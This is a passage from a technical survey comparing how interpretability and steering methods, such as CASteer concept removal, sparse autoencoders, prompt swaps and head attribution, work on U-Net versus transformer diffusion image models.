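For steering, a direct comparison exists. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, ran one method on two U-Nets and on the transformer SANA. They averaged the difference between cross-attention outputs for prompts with and without a concept, which gives a direction s for each layer. If c is the output at one image position and s has length 1, they remove the concept with

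c ← c − β · (s · c) · s

The dot product s · c estimates how much of the concept is present at that position. With c = (3, 4), s = (1, 0) and β = 2, the dot product is 3 and the result is (−3, 4). This reverses the part of c along s and preserves the length of c. An optional clipping rule leaves positions with a negative dot product unchanged.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, scaling the change in this way lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 78.5 to 45.8, while subtracting a fixed amount lowered it to 72.7 at best. The table gives the results with clipping, before and after steering.

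| Model | Backbone | Nudity detections | Unsafe pictures | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 646 → 7 | 48.9% → 25.6% | 78.5 → 48.5 |
| SDXL | U-Net | 282 → 26 | 42.0% → 26.6% | 74.3 → 48.6 |
| SANA | Transformer | 91 → 2 | 46.1% → 30.5% | 79.7 → 48.2 |

The method works on both backbones, and the two U-Nets differ from each other about as much as they differ from SANA. The team also obtained the vectors differently, measuring them at every step for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but taking them from distilled one-step versions of SDXL and SANA.

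CASteer steers cross-attention outputs, which have no direct counterpart in FLUX.1 because each image token's attention output there mixes information from text and image tokens. SHIFT instead steers the text stream, which a U-Net doesn't have. The best steering sites therefore differ. Gaintseva and colleagues report that CASteer produced unusable pictures when applied outside the cross-attention layers, whereas the attention output was the worse site for SHIFT.

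SHIFT left about a sixth of the nudity detections on FLUX.1 schnell, a larger share than CASteer left on any of its three models. SANA is also a transformer, and its result rules out the transformer backbone in general as the cause.

Surkov and colleagues' experiments with SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 suggest that sparse dictionaries also work on both U-Nets and transformers. Gaintseva and colleagues report 18 remaining detections when SAeUron, which uses a sparse autoencoder, is used to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, close to the 7 for CASteer.

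Training a separate dictionary for every part of a U-Net makes the features hard to compare. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary across blocks and denoising steps. For each block, it ranks features by how much their share of the total activation rises when the prompt contains the concept. It excludes features active more than 90% of the time, which would otherwise dominate the ranking, then changes the ten highest-ranked features.

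### Do transformers lack a coarse-to-fine order?

Avrahami and colleagues say that a U-Net's early and middle layers determine shape and colour and its later layers control finer details, but that transformers lack this structure. The results from SDXL fit their description of U-Nets. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered only the last 36 of its 70 cross-attention layers, they removed Van Gogh's style as completely as when they steered all of them, and changed other painters' styles less. They removed Snoopy less completely this way, with the CLIP score falling to 57.2, compared with 48.7 when they steered every layer. LocoGen also found that the layers controlling objects in SDXL come well before those controlling style.

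Transformers seem to have a similar order, however. *U-REPA* concludes from earlier studies that a transformer's early layers form meaningful outlines and its deeper layers refine the details. The block-by-block experiments on FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image also suggest that earlier blocks handle content and later blocks handle detail.

The claim that transformers have no coarse-to-fine order is therefore too strong. FLUX.1 has such an order, but only as a tendency, and because its resolution is constant, researchers can't use resolution to work out where to look for layout or texture.

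### What else differs between the models

A comparison between SDXL and FLUX.1-dev involves much more than the backbone:

- **Size:** Shin and colleagues give 2.6 billion parameters for SDXL's denoiser and 11.9 billion for FLUX.1-dev's. At 2 billion, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is a closer match for SDXL.
- **Text encoder:** SDXL uses two CLIP encoders, while FLUX.1 uses T5 and CLIP. DeepFloyd suggests that the encoder can affect where knowledge appears to be, even among U-Nets.
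- **Training objective:** The older U-Nets usually predict noise, while FLUX.1 predicts a velocity. This changes what an intermediate state has to contain.
- **Distillation:** Some experiments use models that need only one to four steps, such as SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, while others use slower ones.
- **Diversity:** Avrahami and colleagues say that flow-matching models produce less varied pictures. In their example, SDXL draws a different dog and cat when the prompt changes but the seed stays the same, while FLUX.1 changes them less. An edit in FLUX.1 could therefore look more precise partly because the model tends to keep the picture stable anyway.

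A fairer test would train both designs the same way. *U-DiTs* (2024) does this for image quality, comparing a U-shaped transformer with an ordinary one of similar size after 400,000 training iterations. The U shape alone gave only a limited advantage. Running prompt swaps and bottleneck edits on such a pair would show how much the shape matters for interpretability.

### Which design suits which method?

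| Method | Backbone | Site | Best evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer bypass | U-Net | Residual units inside blocks | No counterpart of the vital-layer test found | Changing shapes and long skip connections |
| Layer bypass | Transformer | Any block | Vital layers in FLUX.1-dev (Avrahami and colleagues) | Damage doesn't reveal a block's function |
| Depth lens | U-Net | No common site | No direct test found | Most states don't fit the output layer |
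| Depth lens | Transformer | Image state after any block | Trained readouts on Qwen-Image-Edit (Kang and colleagues) | Noise and scale can mislead |
| Prompt swap | U-Net | Cross-attention input | Few control layers in SDXL (Basu and colleagues) | Location can depend on the prompt |
| Prompt swap | Transformer | Cross-attention input or text stream | Six kinds of knowledge (Zarei and colleagues) | Text states in FLUX.1 absorb image information |
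| Head attribution | U-Net | Cross-attention heads | Ordered weakening (Park and colleagues) | Covers only heads that read text |
| Head attribution | Transformer | Joint-attention heads | Missing objects restored with 300 heads (Baek and colleagues) | Effects spread over many heads |
| Steering | U-Net | Bottleneck or cross-attention output | Concept removal (Gaintseva and colleagues) | Strength has to vary with the content |
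| Steering | Transformer | Cross-attention output or text stream | Concept removal in SANA (Gaintseva and colleagues) and FLUX.1 (Konovalova and colleagues) | Removing a small feature can change the whole picture |
| Sparse dictionaries | U-Net | Updates from selected blocks | Feature transfer in SDXL Turbo (Surkov and colleagues) | Some clear features have little effect |
| Sparse dictionaries | Transformer | Residual stream or feed-forward layers | Interventions on traced features (Mazur and colleagues) | Dead features and incomplete reconstruction |

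Transformers are better than U-Nets for layer bypass and the depth lens because every transformer block's input and output have the same shape. This makes the experiments easier to run, but the results aren't necessarily easier to interpret.

For prompt swaps and head attribution, how text enters the model matters more than whether the backbone is a transformer or a U-Net. Cross-attention allows cleaner experiments because the prompt encoding stays fixed, and the transformers PixArt and SANA use it as U-Nets do. Joint attention may still give more precise maps of where a word applies in the image.

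The bottleneck of a U-Net is a convenient place to steer an attribute such as a smile. CASteer can remove concepts from both U-Nets and transformers, so neither has a clear advantage for removing them.

The evidence that sparse dictionaries can transfer and remove single concepts is stronger for U-Nets than for transformers, but tracing how features influence one another has gone further in transformers. Mazur and colleagues point out that earlier methods explained a concept through one kind of component or scored each component separately.
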